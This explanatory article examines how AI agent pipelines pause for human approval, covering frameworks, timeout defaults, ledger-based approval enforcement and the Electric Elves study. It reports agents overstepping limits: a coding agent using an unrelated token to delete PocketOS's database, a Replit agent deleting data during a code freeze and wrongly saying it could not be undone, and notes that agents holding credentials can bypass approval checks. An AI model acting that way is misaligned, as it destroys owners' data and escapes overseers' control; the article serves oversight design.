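# The cost of pausing AI agent pipelines for human approval

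## How an agent pipeline stops for a human decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps in a task, one at a time. The model only produces text, so it affects the world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel order 123" that ordinary software executes. Some tool calls only look something up. Others send an email, charge a card or delete a file. These have external effects, meaning changes outside the system's own records that its software cannot simply erase.

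A developer can divide one job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Developers usually draw such a multi-agent pipeline as a graph, with a box for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. In a guide to Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building these pipelines, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an order cancellation in which one step finds the order, the next cancels it, and the last emails the customer. A graph can also branch, so that two agents work on the same question at once and a later step starts only when both have finished. An orchestrator, which may be a plain program or another agent, assigns the steps and decides which one runs next. An agent that needs the result of a paused step is called a downstream agent.

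An approval gate is a point in the pipeline where an action waits for an authorised person to approve it. Published guidance reserves these gates for consequential actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts actions by risk instead. Lookups go ahead unreviewed, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval.

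An approval gate also has to be hard to bypass. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) considers a coding agent that proposes a change to a company's software. Before agents, the person who approved such a change typically also held the credential needed to put it into effect. Now the agent's process may hold that credential while the reviewer reads the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without approval. The paper proposes giving the credential to separate software that applies the change only after it finds a matching approval on record.

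### One pause from start to finish

A pause begins when the agent proposes an action that its developer has set to require human approval. The surrounding software records the exact details of the tool call without running it.

Next the software saves its place. The saved copy, or checkpoint, has to hold more than the pending action. In Agent Framework, according to Microsoft, it contains the current state of every step, the messages waiting for the next round of work, the open requests and any data the steps share. The software saves all this because people can take hours to answer. ZenML's *Human in the loop*, a tutorial from a company that makes tools for running agents, compares two ways of waiting four hours for an operator. A program can stop at a prompt and stay open, but then a reboot or a software update during the wait loses the run. Or it can write its position to durable storage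 and shut down, and a new process can pick up from there when the answer comes. This second kind of wait uses almost no computing power. The tutorial treats it as free, but the downstream agents still wait four hours.

Then the request goes to a person by email, chat message or a queue in an approval application. The information that person sees varies considerably. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences before sending the notification, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little more than approve it without scrutiny.

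The reviewer may approve or reject the action, and in some systems may also edit it. After an edit, the software runs a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the record has to show which version the reviewer accepted. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content, and any later change to the content voids the approval. An approval is stale if the action or the facts have changed since it was given. The hash catches changes to the recorded content, but not changes in the world that nobody recorded.

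Finally, the software loads the checkpoint and passes the answer to the step that requested it. If the person approved the action, it runs and the orchestrator can start the downstream agents. If the person refused, the agent receives the refusal and may try something else.

### Three frameworks

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, lets a developer call a function named "interrupt" at any point inside a step. According to LangChain's documentation, the call suspends the run indefinitely while the framework saves the state and passes the question to the application. To continue, the application starts the graph again with the same identifier and the person's answer. The step restarts from its beginning rather than from the line where it stopped, so any code above the interrupt runs a second time. LangChain therefore advises developers to put code with external effects after the interrupt.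 It also advises them to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, because these may have changed.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks individual tools, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that when the model calls such a tool, the run returns a list of pending approvals and a state from which it can resume. The application records a yes or no for each item and continues the same run. If the review will take a while, the application can store the state and resume later. The procedure is the same for tools deeper in the pipeline, such as those inside an agent that another agent is using as a tool.

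In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the approval gate can be a node in the graph called a request port, which sends a question and waits for a reply. In Microsoft's expense claim example, a manager approves the claim, then a budget reviewer and a compliance reviewer look at it in parallel, and the reimbursement step starts only when both have replied. Checkpoints include open requests, and Microsoft notes that restoring a checkpoint issues them again, so a crash during the wait does not lose the question.

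All three can therefore stop for hours and pick up again, but a developer cannot assume that a pause works the same way everywhere. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks and found that they differ even on whether finished work runs again after a resume. Developers must also decide much of what happens when nobody replies. The cloud company Cloudflare offers an approval gate that can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running, yet the sample code in its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* times out after seven days.

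### What the other agents do meanwhile

A blocking wait stops the agent and whatever depends on it until a person answers, while a non-blocking wait holds up only the action awaiting approval and lets the agent continue with other work.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software that agents operate, describes a non-blocking wait. An agent that reaches a gate immediately receives an identifier for the pending approval and an estimate of the waiting time. It can then take up another task, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative, and it returns to the paused job when notified of the reviewer's decision. This is meant to keep one risky operation from freezing a whole session. The benefit depends on how much other work there is. An agent with nothing else to do still has to wait, as does a downstream agent that needs the result of the paused job.

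Whether waiting for approval blocks other work also depends partly on how the framework schedules steps. LangGraph and Agent Framework both run a graph in rounds, called supersteps. All the steps that are ready run in parallel, and the next round begins only when every one of them has finished. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* warns that one slow step can therefore hold up a parallel branch that doesn't need its result. The warning is about slow steps in general, but approvals can have a similar effect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows with one gate in each. Actions in the same round as the gate all went ahead during the pause, though a manager might have expected it to stop some of them. Actions downstream of the gate waited, as did parallel actions due in later rounds, even those unrelated to the decision.

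### How common approval gates are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems, or 71%, can pause during a run and ask a person to approve an action. Only five of the papers and four of the plugins offer such a mechanism, so companies have been shipping approval gates with rather little research to guide them.

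The systems differ in what they submit for approval and when. Most of the 15 request approval for individual commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs actions freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do, and requests approval only when an action would reach outside it. These choices determine how often a pipeline stops, which the 71% figure doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and counted the systems that offer approval, whether or not customers use it.

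Workflows may use human approval much less often than products offer it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built on n8n, a tool for connecting language models to other software. A person came between the model's output and the action that followed in only 2.78% of them. In 68.32%, the output led to an action directly or through programmed logic. The survey counted products, while this study counted individual workflows, many of which may contain nothing worth a manager's time. Still, the survey does not show that a person reviews most agent actions before they take effect.

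### An invented example: the retailer's price cut

The following case is fictional, and later sections return to it. A retailer uses four agents to prepare a sale. The stock agent reserves 500 units from a supplier, who will hold them for four hours. The pricing agent proposes a price cut, which a manager must approve. If the manager approves it, the publishing agent will put the new price on the website. The advertising agent has already read the proposed price from the shared data and booked a campaign that quotes it, without waiting for the manager's decision.

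| Agent | What it needs | Position while the manager has not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Nothing from the other agents | Finished; the supplier's hold is running down |
| Pricing | The reserved stock | Paused at the approval gate |
| Publishing | The manager's approval | Has not started |
| Advertising | The proposed price | Finished; the campaign is booked |

If the manager answers within twenty minutes, nobody notices the pause. A long meeting or a day off can cause problems. The software can save the pricing agent's state and restore it perfectly a day later, but it can't postpone the supplier's deadline, and the advertising agent's booking has already taken effect outside the pipeline. A non-blocking wait would let the pricing agent move on to other products, but the sale wouldn't be published any sooner.

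Pausing for approval can cause four problems. Later steps are delayed, because the publishing agent cannot begin until the manager answers. Facts go out of date, so by the time the manager approves the price in the fifth hour, the retailer no longer has the stock on hold. Records conflict, since the campaign quotes one price and the website shows another. Reviewers also tire, so a manager who gets dozens of these requests a day may start approving them unread.

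People who design such systems can answer these costs in four ways:

- Wait as long as it takes: the old price stays on the website until the manager decides, even if the supplier's hold lapses first.
- Set a time limit with a default: if the manager has not answered by a deadline, the software refuses the change, goes ahead with it, passes the request to someone else or moves to a safe hold, a state in which the system can stay for some time without harm growing.
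- Act first and revert if necessary: the new price goes live at once, and if the manager later objects, the software restores the old one and makes up for what it cannot erase, for example with refunds.
- Use an automated reviewer: a model or a set of rules approves or blocks routine price changes, and the manager sees only the unusual ones.

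## The case for waiting until a person answers

The simplest policy for an approval gate is to hold the action until someone with authority says yes or no, even if that takes a week. The main argument for this policy is that wrongly blocking an action is much easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. If a manager wrongly refuses a price cut, the pricing agent can propose it again the next day, and the retailer has lost only a day of extra sales. But if an agent wrongly deletes the customer database, reversing the decision the next day doesn't restore the records.

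A rough calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *r* the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Review then saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. If the person takes *T* hours and each hour of delay costs *d*, waiting is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *d* × *T*.

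Suppose, for illustration, that one deletion in a thousand is a mistake, each mistake costs $2 million, and the reviewer catches half of them. Each review is then worth $1,000, enough to justify ten hours of delay at $100 an hour. If the worst outcome is a $2,000 loss from a badly chosen price, the same review is worth $1 and justifies 36 seconds of delay. The argument for waiting is therefore very strong for a small class of actions and weak for most others. It also assumes that reviewers catch a fair share of bad actions and that delay costs money but does no other harm. Later sections present reasons to doubt both assumptions.

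The calculation alone doesn't justify waiting forever, because *T* has no upper limit. Supporters of an open-ended wait must also argue that an hour without a reply doesn't show whether the action is safe. If anything, it suggests that nobody with authority is paying attention, and that is a bad time to do something irreversible.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a single command destroyed the database and the backups stored with it.

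According to a summary on the news aggregator Bubbles, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete volumes, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, but cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account.

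This is close to an ideal case for waiting. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone needed the volume deleted that afternoon, so even a long wait would have done little harm. But an approval gate on the tools a developer has listed for the agent may not help if the agent can find a credential and call the cloud provider directly.

A written instruction is weaker still. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The user, investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to freeze the code, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction if the model failed to follow it.

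Lemkin also got his data back, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had apparently believed the agent when it told him it could not undo the deletion, although The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. These recoveries weaken the claim that deletion is always final, but neither agent had established before acting that the data was recoverable. Some owners may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season that now cannot air.

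### Accountability and Article 14

The second argument is that an open-ended wait makes a specific person responsible for every gated action that runs. That person can explain the decision, and the organisation can hold them to it. If a system proceeds when nobody replies, some actions will run without anyone having approved them, and the only person responsible will be whoever chose that setting months earlier.

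Recording who approved an action can be a formality, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose *Guarded Commits* design is discussed below, point out that a log entry recording a person's approval doesn't show what they saw, which version they accepted or which policy applied. Accountability therefore requires recording these details as well as pausing for approval.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but it does not require a general approval gate. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output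 and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

A company could meet much of that with good monitoring and a stop button. Only one paragraph requires an open-ended wait. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

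Article 14 does not apply yet either. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to a statement by the EU's Council in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The retailer's price cut would probably never fall under these rules, so requiring a manager to approve it would be the company's own choice.

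### Tying the approval to the action

Waiting two days for an approval is of little use if the software then runs something other than what was approved. *Guarded Commits* is the most complete published attempt to prevent this. In its design, a developer lays out the job as a graph with four kinds of step: retrieving information, verifying it, asking a person, and taking an action that the system cannot cleanly undo. Before the run starts, a validator works out which approval gates each route to the action must pass through.

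The approvals go into a ledger, where software can add entries but cannot change existing ones. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence, which might include the proposed code change and its test results. The system then records that evidence, the decision, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the time. The action cannot run until the ledger contains a valid entry for it.

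Software called the commit adapter enforces this precondition. Only the adapter holds the credential, which for the retailer would be the key needed to publish prices to the website. The adapter checks four conditions before using the key. The table applies them to the retailer, supposing that the pricing agent has proposed a price of $40.

| Condition | What must hold | What the adapter would block |
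|---|---|---|
| Path coverage | The route that the run actually took includes a completed gate of the required type | A price that reached publishing by a shortcut for clearance goods, with no manager on that route |
| Fixed policy and ledger | The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed when the run began | An approval under last month's policy, in a run that began after the retailer started requiring the finance director's consent |
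| Identical content | The action uses exactly what the reviewer accepted, including any edit | Publishing $40 after the manager changed the proposal to $42 |
| Valid reuse or automation | An earlier decision counts again only if the context matches, the reviewer's authority is still good and the system writes a fresh entry; an automatic rule must pass its own declared checks | Reusing the approval of an identical cut from a manager who has since lost the authority to give it |

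If any check fails, the adapter blocks the price change and sends it back for validation or a new decision. The adapter may use each decision only once per run. If the website fails just after the approval, the adapter retries with a key derived from the ledger entry, so the website can recognise the repeat request. Whether the price change happens exactly once depends on the website handling that key properly.

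The retailer's case also shows gaps in the conditions. The advertising agent booked its campaign without approval, and the adapter would have stopped it only if the retailer's policy had listed bookings as needing a gate. The adapter also would not detect that the supplier's hold had lapsed, since the price itself is unchanged. The second condition causes a problem when waits are long, because the system fixes the policy at the start. A run that began before the finance director's rule could still go through under the old policy a week later.

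Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what they could of this design without deploying it. They generated 999 artificial plans and gave some of them one of three faults: a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, or a gate that covered only some of the routes. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. This shows that the checking algorithm works on faults the researchers thought of, but the test didn't measure whether an agent could get around the adapter.

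They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces of human review. Of these, 33,056 were code changes by agents, 236,532 were machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and 1,447 came from a writing assistant. The rebuilt record reproduced the content's hash in all 252,386 cases where content was recorded. None of the traces included proof of a reviewer's authority, so they tested the authority check only on made-up credentials.

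If the system had reused earlier decisions where it could, it would have avoided only 0.9% of the code reviews, compared with 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72% of the decisions about writing suggestions. But in the writing data, the reused decision differed from the person's in about 38% of the avoided reviews. A rule that skipped review for short, apparently low-risk translations did worse, because its outcome differed from the person's decision in roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because people may edit the same sentence differently on different days, but they are a reason to ask again before assuming that an earlier approval still applies.

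The study does not compare its design with a deployed approval system, such as GitHub's branch protection for code. It shows that the records are feasible, but not whether they prevent more bad actions than existing tools do. The design also depends entirely on keeping the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. An agent with that access could skip the adapter.

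### Does waiting waste machine time?

The way an agent waits for a person determines whether it ties up a computer and runs up a bill, a common objection to waiting. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) compares three methods. Let *c* be the cost of one turn, meaning a model call and the tool calls that follow it.

An agent can poll, which means waking up at intervals to check for an answer. Over a wait of length *T* with checks every *p* hours, it takes *n* = *T*/*p* turns. Each check also lengthens the history that the model has to reread at the next one. If every earlier check adds *h* to the cost of a turn, the total is about

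*nc* + *hn*(*n* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the waiting time. Alternatively, the agent can stay inside a single tool call until the answer arrives. That takes only one turn, but it fails if the connection times out first.

The third method is to stop altogether. On the Agent Board, a shared table of tasks, an agent posts a note about what it is waiting for, subscribes to that task and ends its turn, so no process keeps running. When someone posts an answer to the task, the system starts the agent's next turn. Waiting costs one turn to stop and one to resume, or 2*c*, whether the person takes three seconds or three days.

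Hunt and colleagues checked this with a simulated job that took between ten minutes and 24 hours. The table shows the average number of tokens used. Tokens are fragments of text, and providers usually charge for models by the token.

| Way of waiting | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 15 minutes, keeping the full history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Check every 15 minutes, seeing only the current status | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
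| Plain script that calls the agent when the job ends | 203 | 204 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |

Holding one tool call open worked for the ten-minute job but failed for every longer one, because the researchers assumed a 60-minute timeout. The board's cost stayed flat, as predicted, but the plain script's cost was also flat and less than a quarter as much. The board uses its extra tokens to write the note and run a second model, the Board Keeper, which matches events to waiting agents. The script may be enough for a simple yes or no, where the approval application already records the manager's click.

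The experiment used one small model, a trivial task and no human reviewers, so the exact figures won't apply to real pipelines. Token use probably still won't rise with the length of the wait, because an agent that isn't running uses no tokens.

Sleeping agents also cause problems. In a second simulation, the Board Keeper failed to wake the right agent in 9 of 250 cases, or 3.6%, and an agent that misses its wake-up keeps waiting. In a third, an agent had to resume a data migration from its own note. After working on 200 tables, it recovered all the facts it needed in only 1 of 20 runs when it chose what to write down. The failed notes usually left out how many tables it had finished. With a checklist of what to record, it succeeded in all 20 runs. The board also cannot detect a deadlock, in which two agents each wait for the other. A developer who relies on sleeping agents therefore needs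 some way to find lost requests.

### A protocol change that makes pausing easier

Standard software is moving the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a method many developers once used for approvals in the middle of a tool call. The tool's server kept a connection open to the agent's software and held the half-finished call in memory. If the server restarted or the connection timed out while the person was deciding, the call was lost.

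On 28 July, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version of the standard that removes the open connection. The server replies that it needs input and ends the request. The agent's software asks the person, then resends the original call with the answer and the saved state from the server's reply, so any copy of the server can finish the job. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask people to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data.

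In Caldeira's worked example, an agent tries to run a script that deletes a table of old users from a live database. The server returns a form and a signed token that names the database and the script, and it refuses any retry if either differs. The token expires after five minutes. The Model Context Protocol specification *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) also recommends a short expiry, to limit how long anyone could reuse a stolen token.

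If the manager replies after lunch, the token will have expired and the agent's software will have to start the call again. A developer can still let the request stay open for days, but the wait has to happen in the agent's software or an approval queue, and the tool has to be called again once the person is ready.

According to the MCP specification, its recommended checks do not ensure that a token works only once, so a server must enforce that itself if running the action twice would do damage. The answer also arrives from the agent's side. The signature protects the saved state, but the server still relies on the agent's software to have asked a person. MCP makes pausing easier, but an adapter still has to check for a real approval.

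### Holding one action while the agent continues

Even if waiting costs nothing, it wastes the agent's time when the agent has other work to do. The non-blocking design described earlier from *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) avoids this. The system also saves the action's parameters at the time of the request and uses them after approval, so the agent cannot change them in the meantime.

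Pan and Hou also limit how often the system asks for approval. Each tool has a basic risk level, which the system raises if, for example, an action affects more than ten items or can't be undone, and lowers if it affects only one. Actions that end up at high risk or above need approval. A medium-risk price change to one product would run without approval if nothing else raised its risk, while the same change to a dozen products would wait for a manager. In their own business software, 20 of 85 tools require approval. They don't report how long people took to answer or how much work the agents did in the meantime, so the benefit of not blocking is inferred from the design rather than measured.

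Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that stopping for human input during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to limit the delay, such as finding a way to ask a person or making its choices clear and easy to reverse, and to keep working productively in the meantime. But it asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes in autonomous work can spread further. It considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

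This fits the calculation at the start of the section, in which only a large possible loss justifies a long delay. Unlike an approval gate, it relies on the model to recognise the dangerous moment. Three months later, an agent running on a Claude model deleted PocketOS's database without asking first. A company that wants a guaranteed wait before destructive actions has to build it outside the model.

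The publishing agent still needs an approved price, even if waiting uses few resources or doesn't block other work. Starting it with a guessed price would defeat the purpose of the gate. If the manager never sees the request and the wait has no time limit, the software will never stop waiting or send the request to someone else.

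## The case for a time limit with a default answer

The main argument for a time limit is that an open-ended wait already has a default that nobody chose. While the retailer's manager is silent, the price doesn't change, just as if the manager had refused. But an actual refusal would let the pricing agent propose a smaller cut and the stock agent release the 500 units. Without an answer, both agents wait while the supplier's hold gets closer to expiring.

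Researchers have given little attention to what happens when a user doesn't answer an approval request. Wang and colleagues surveyed approval mechanisms in papers and products and compared them on six features, including what triggers a request and which replies the user can give, but none of the six covers this case.

### Four responses to silence

Each default rests on a different assumption about what the silence means or what a delay does.

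| Default | The price cut at the deadline | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The old price stays, and the pricing agent learns that its request failed | Leaving things as they are does little harm, and the agent can ask again |
| Proceed | The new price goes live | The manager saw the request and had time to object, or a mistake would be cheap |
| Pass to someone else | The manager's deputy gets the request, with a new deadline | The deputy is available, has the authority and knows enough to decide |
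| Safe hold | The old price stays, and the retailer pays the supplier to extend the hold | The pipeline can stay in that state for some time without growing harm |

Refusing by default is usually the cautious choice, but not when the problem can get worse without action. *Wait for approval*, a guide from the search and security software company Elastic, includes a sample workflow in which a person decides whether to isolate a computer that has set off an alert. If nobody responds within 24 hours, the step fails and the possibly infected computer stays connected.

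Passing the request on helps if the first person is away, but the deputy may not answer either, so the chain still needs to end with one of the other three defaults. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for large groups of agents, an expired request goes to the waiting agent's superior. The superior receives the original request and the evidence so far, and can ask for clarification, assign replacement work or revise an outdated dependency. The software never treats a missing answer as acceptance. Before an agent begins a required wait, the software also checks that the recipient can answer without needing that agent's result first. This guards against the kind of deadlock that the Agent Board, described earlier, cannot detect.

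A safe hold takes the most preparation, because someone has to identify a safe state and make sure the system can reach it. The retailer can get one by paying a fee. Vehicles and aircraft, which a later section covers, may have no safe state they can reach.

The distinction between refusing and proceeding by default predates AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer deciding everything. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level six, it tells the person in time to stop the action and goes ahead unless they do. Changing the default from "refuse" to "proceed" moves an approval gate from level five to level six, even if the manager sees the same message and buttons. Passing the request on keeps the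 gate at level five if someone in the chain must eventually say yes. A safe hold is harder to assign to a level, because the price cut still needs approval but the system pays the supplier's fee without asking. Someone therefore has to authorise that payment beforehand.

### What current tools do when a request expires

Many approval tools treat an expired request as a refusal, but their time limits range from minutes to a month. Elastic's default is 24 hours. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a software release awaiting review fails automatically after 30 days. OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. Its *Exec approvals* lists three settings for when the agent cannot reach any screen on which to ask for approval: block the command, allow it only if it is on an approved list, or allow everything. The default is to block. For one type of delegated call,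 OpenClaw's approval window is ten minutes. If the time runs out, the call fails and the agent continues its turn. An approval that arrives after the run that requested it has closed cannot authorise the action.

Zapier, a service for linking applications, lets whoever builds a workflow choose whether it ends or continues when the time limit expires without a response. If it continues, it will carry out the next step, such as sending an email or payment, unless the builder has added a filter that runs the later steps only if the decision was "approved".

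A developer can also make "proceed" the default by accident. Cloudflare recommends a time limit, and its sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Two of its examples set a seven-day limit. One stops with an error if no answer has arrived, but the other, which handles expense claims, doesn't check for an answer before processing the expense. If the approval function returns nothing at expiry, as the first example assumes, the second would process a claim that nobody had approved.

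Defaults can change between versions of the same product. According to a copy of older Claude documentation kept by jaan.to, applications had 60 seconds to answer Claude's request to use a tool. After that, Claude treated the lack of an answer as a refusal and tried something else. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* says the request can now stay pending indefinitely, so an application that relied on the old limit would have to set its own.

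Coding agents also ask questions about the work itself, such as which database to use, and some proceed if nobody answers. In the blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a developer complains that Anthropic's coding agent chose an answer by itself after 60 seconds. Users can change the limit to five or ten minutes or turn it off. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, gives the default as "never", so the two accounts may describe different versions.

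Users of Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case, have reported worse problems. According to a reply in the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, when a question times out, Cursor sends the model a message that the user skipped it. The model cannot detect the error, so it continues as if the user had chosen to leave the matter open. The bug report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes the same false message arriving after delays of 44 seconds to about three hours. In a third thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user reports losing answers while still typing them. The question panel then stayed on screen, but the model ignored whatever the user submitted. These are individual complaints about questions rather than approval gates, but a gate with a time limit can fail in the same ways.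 The agent needs a signal that nobody answered, and the software needs a rule for late replies. Databases face a related problem when one machine decides alone after a timeout.

### Electric Elves

The most thorough study of time limits is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), which describes Electric Elves, an office assistant that helped a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Its hardest job was to decide whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday but might not answer, and meanwhile the other people waited in the meeting room, as downstream agents wait for a human's approval.

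The first version learned from each user's past choices. One set of learned rules predicted what the user would want, and another predicted whether the user would want Friday to ask. If Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better, but once the system ran around the clock it made some costly errors:

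- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- When another time limit expired, a Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give.

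The time limit was directly involved in two of the four errors. In both cases it handed the decision to an agent that was bad at making it, although Friday could have postponed the decision with less harm. The other two errors came from learned rules that didn't factor in the harm a wrong cancellation or a fiftieth delay would do.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than choose once between asking and acting. In their notation, H means the human controls the decision and A means the agent does, with a time limit in brackets. H(5)A, the rule behind the errors, gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A third symbol, D, stands for an action that gains time by changing what teammates expect, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Under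 H(5)DH(10)A, the agent would give the human five minutes, postpone the meeting, give the human another ten and then decide itself.

The retailer could similarly pay the supplier to extend the hold, or tell the advertising agent that the price will come tomorrow. Either step does less harm than a wrong price or a lapsed reservation.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. The calculation needs four inputs: how good each party's decisions are, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much the team loses by waiting, and what a D action costs and achieves. For a strategy that asks a person until time *T* and then lets the agent decide, the formula is

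EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

Here *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *W*(*t*) is the total cost of waiting until then, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. The first term covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide.

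If the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, since its prospects are the same at every moment. This favours the open-ended wait, even if the total cost might become large. Buying time is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected cost of waiting by more than it costs. In the plotted example, it is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person answers quickly or never answers. No single strategy or fixed number of postponements is best in every case.

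The calculations for Electric Elves used an assumed average reply time of five minutes for people at their desks and an hour for people on a handheld device. The table shows the expected utility for two kinds of meeting.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once (A) | Wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then agent decides (HA) | Ask, postpone, then agent decides (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
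| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking first and then deciding was better than deciding at once in five cases and equal in the sixth. Waiting indefinitely was always worst, but its enormous losses come from an assumption rather than from measurement. Losses were assumed to grow exponentially with waiting time, which was chosen partly because it simplified the mathematics. The ranking of the other columns is more informative. If the user is away and the meeting is large, asking gains nothing, and postponing makes matters worse.

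The working system used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of choices under uncertainty. It distinguished 2,800 situations for each meeting and chose the best action in each, and it effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. After the change of method, the agents never repeated the four errors. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

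This is good evidence that the plan was usable, but weaker evidence of how much it improved on a plain time limit. The new method replaced the old one, so the two never ran side by side, and the users included the researchers. The model also treated any answer from a user as correct.

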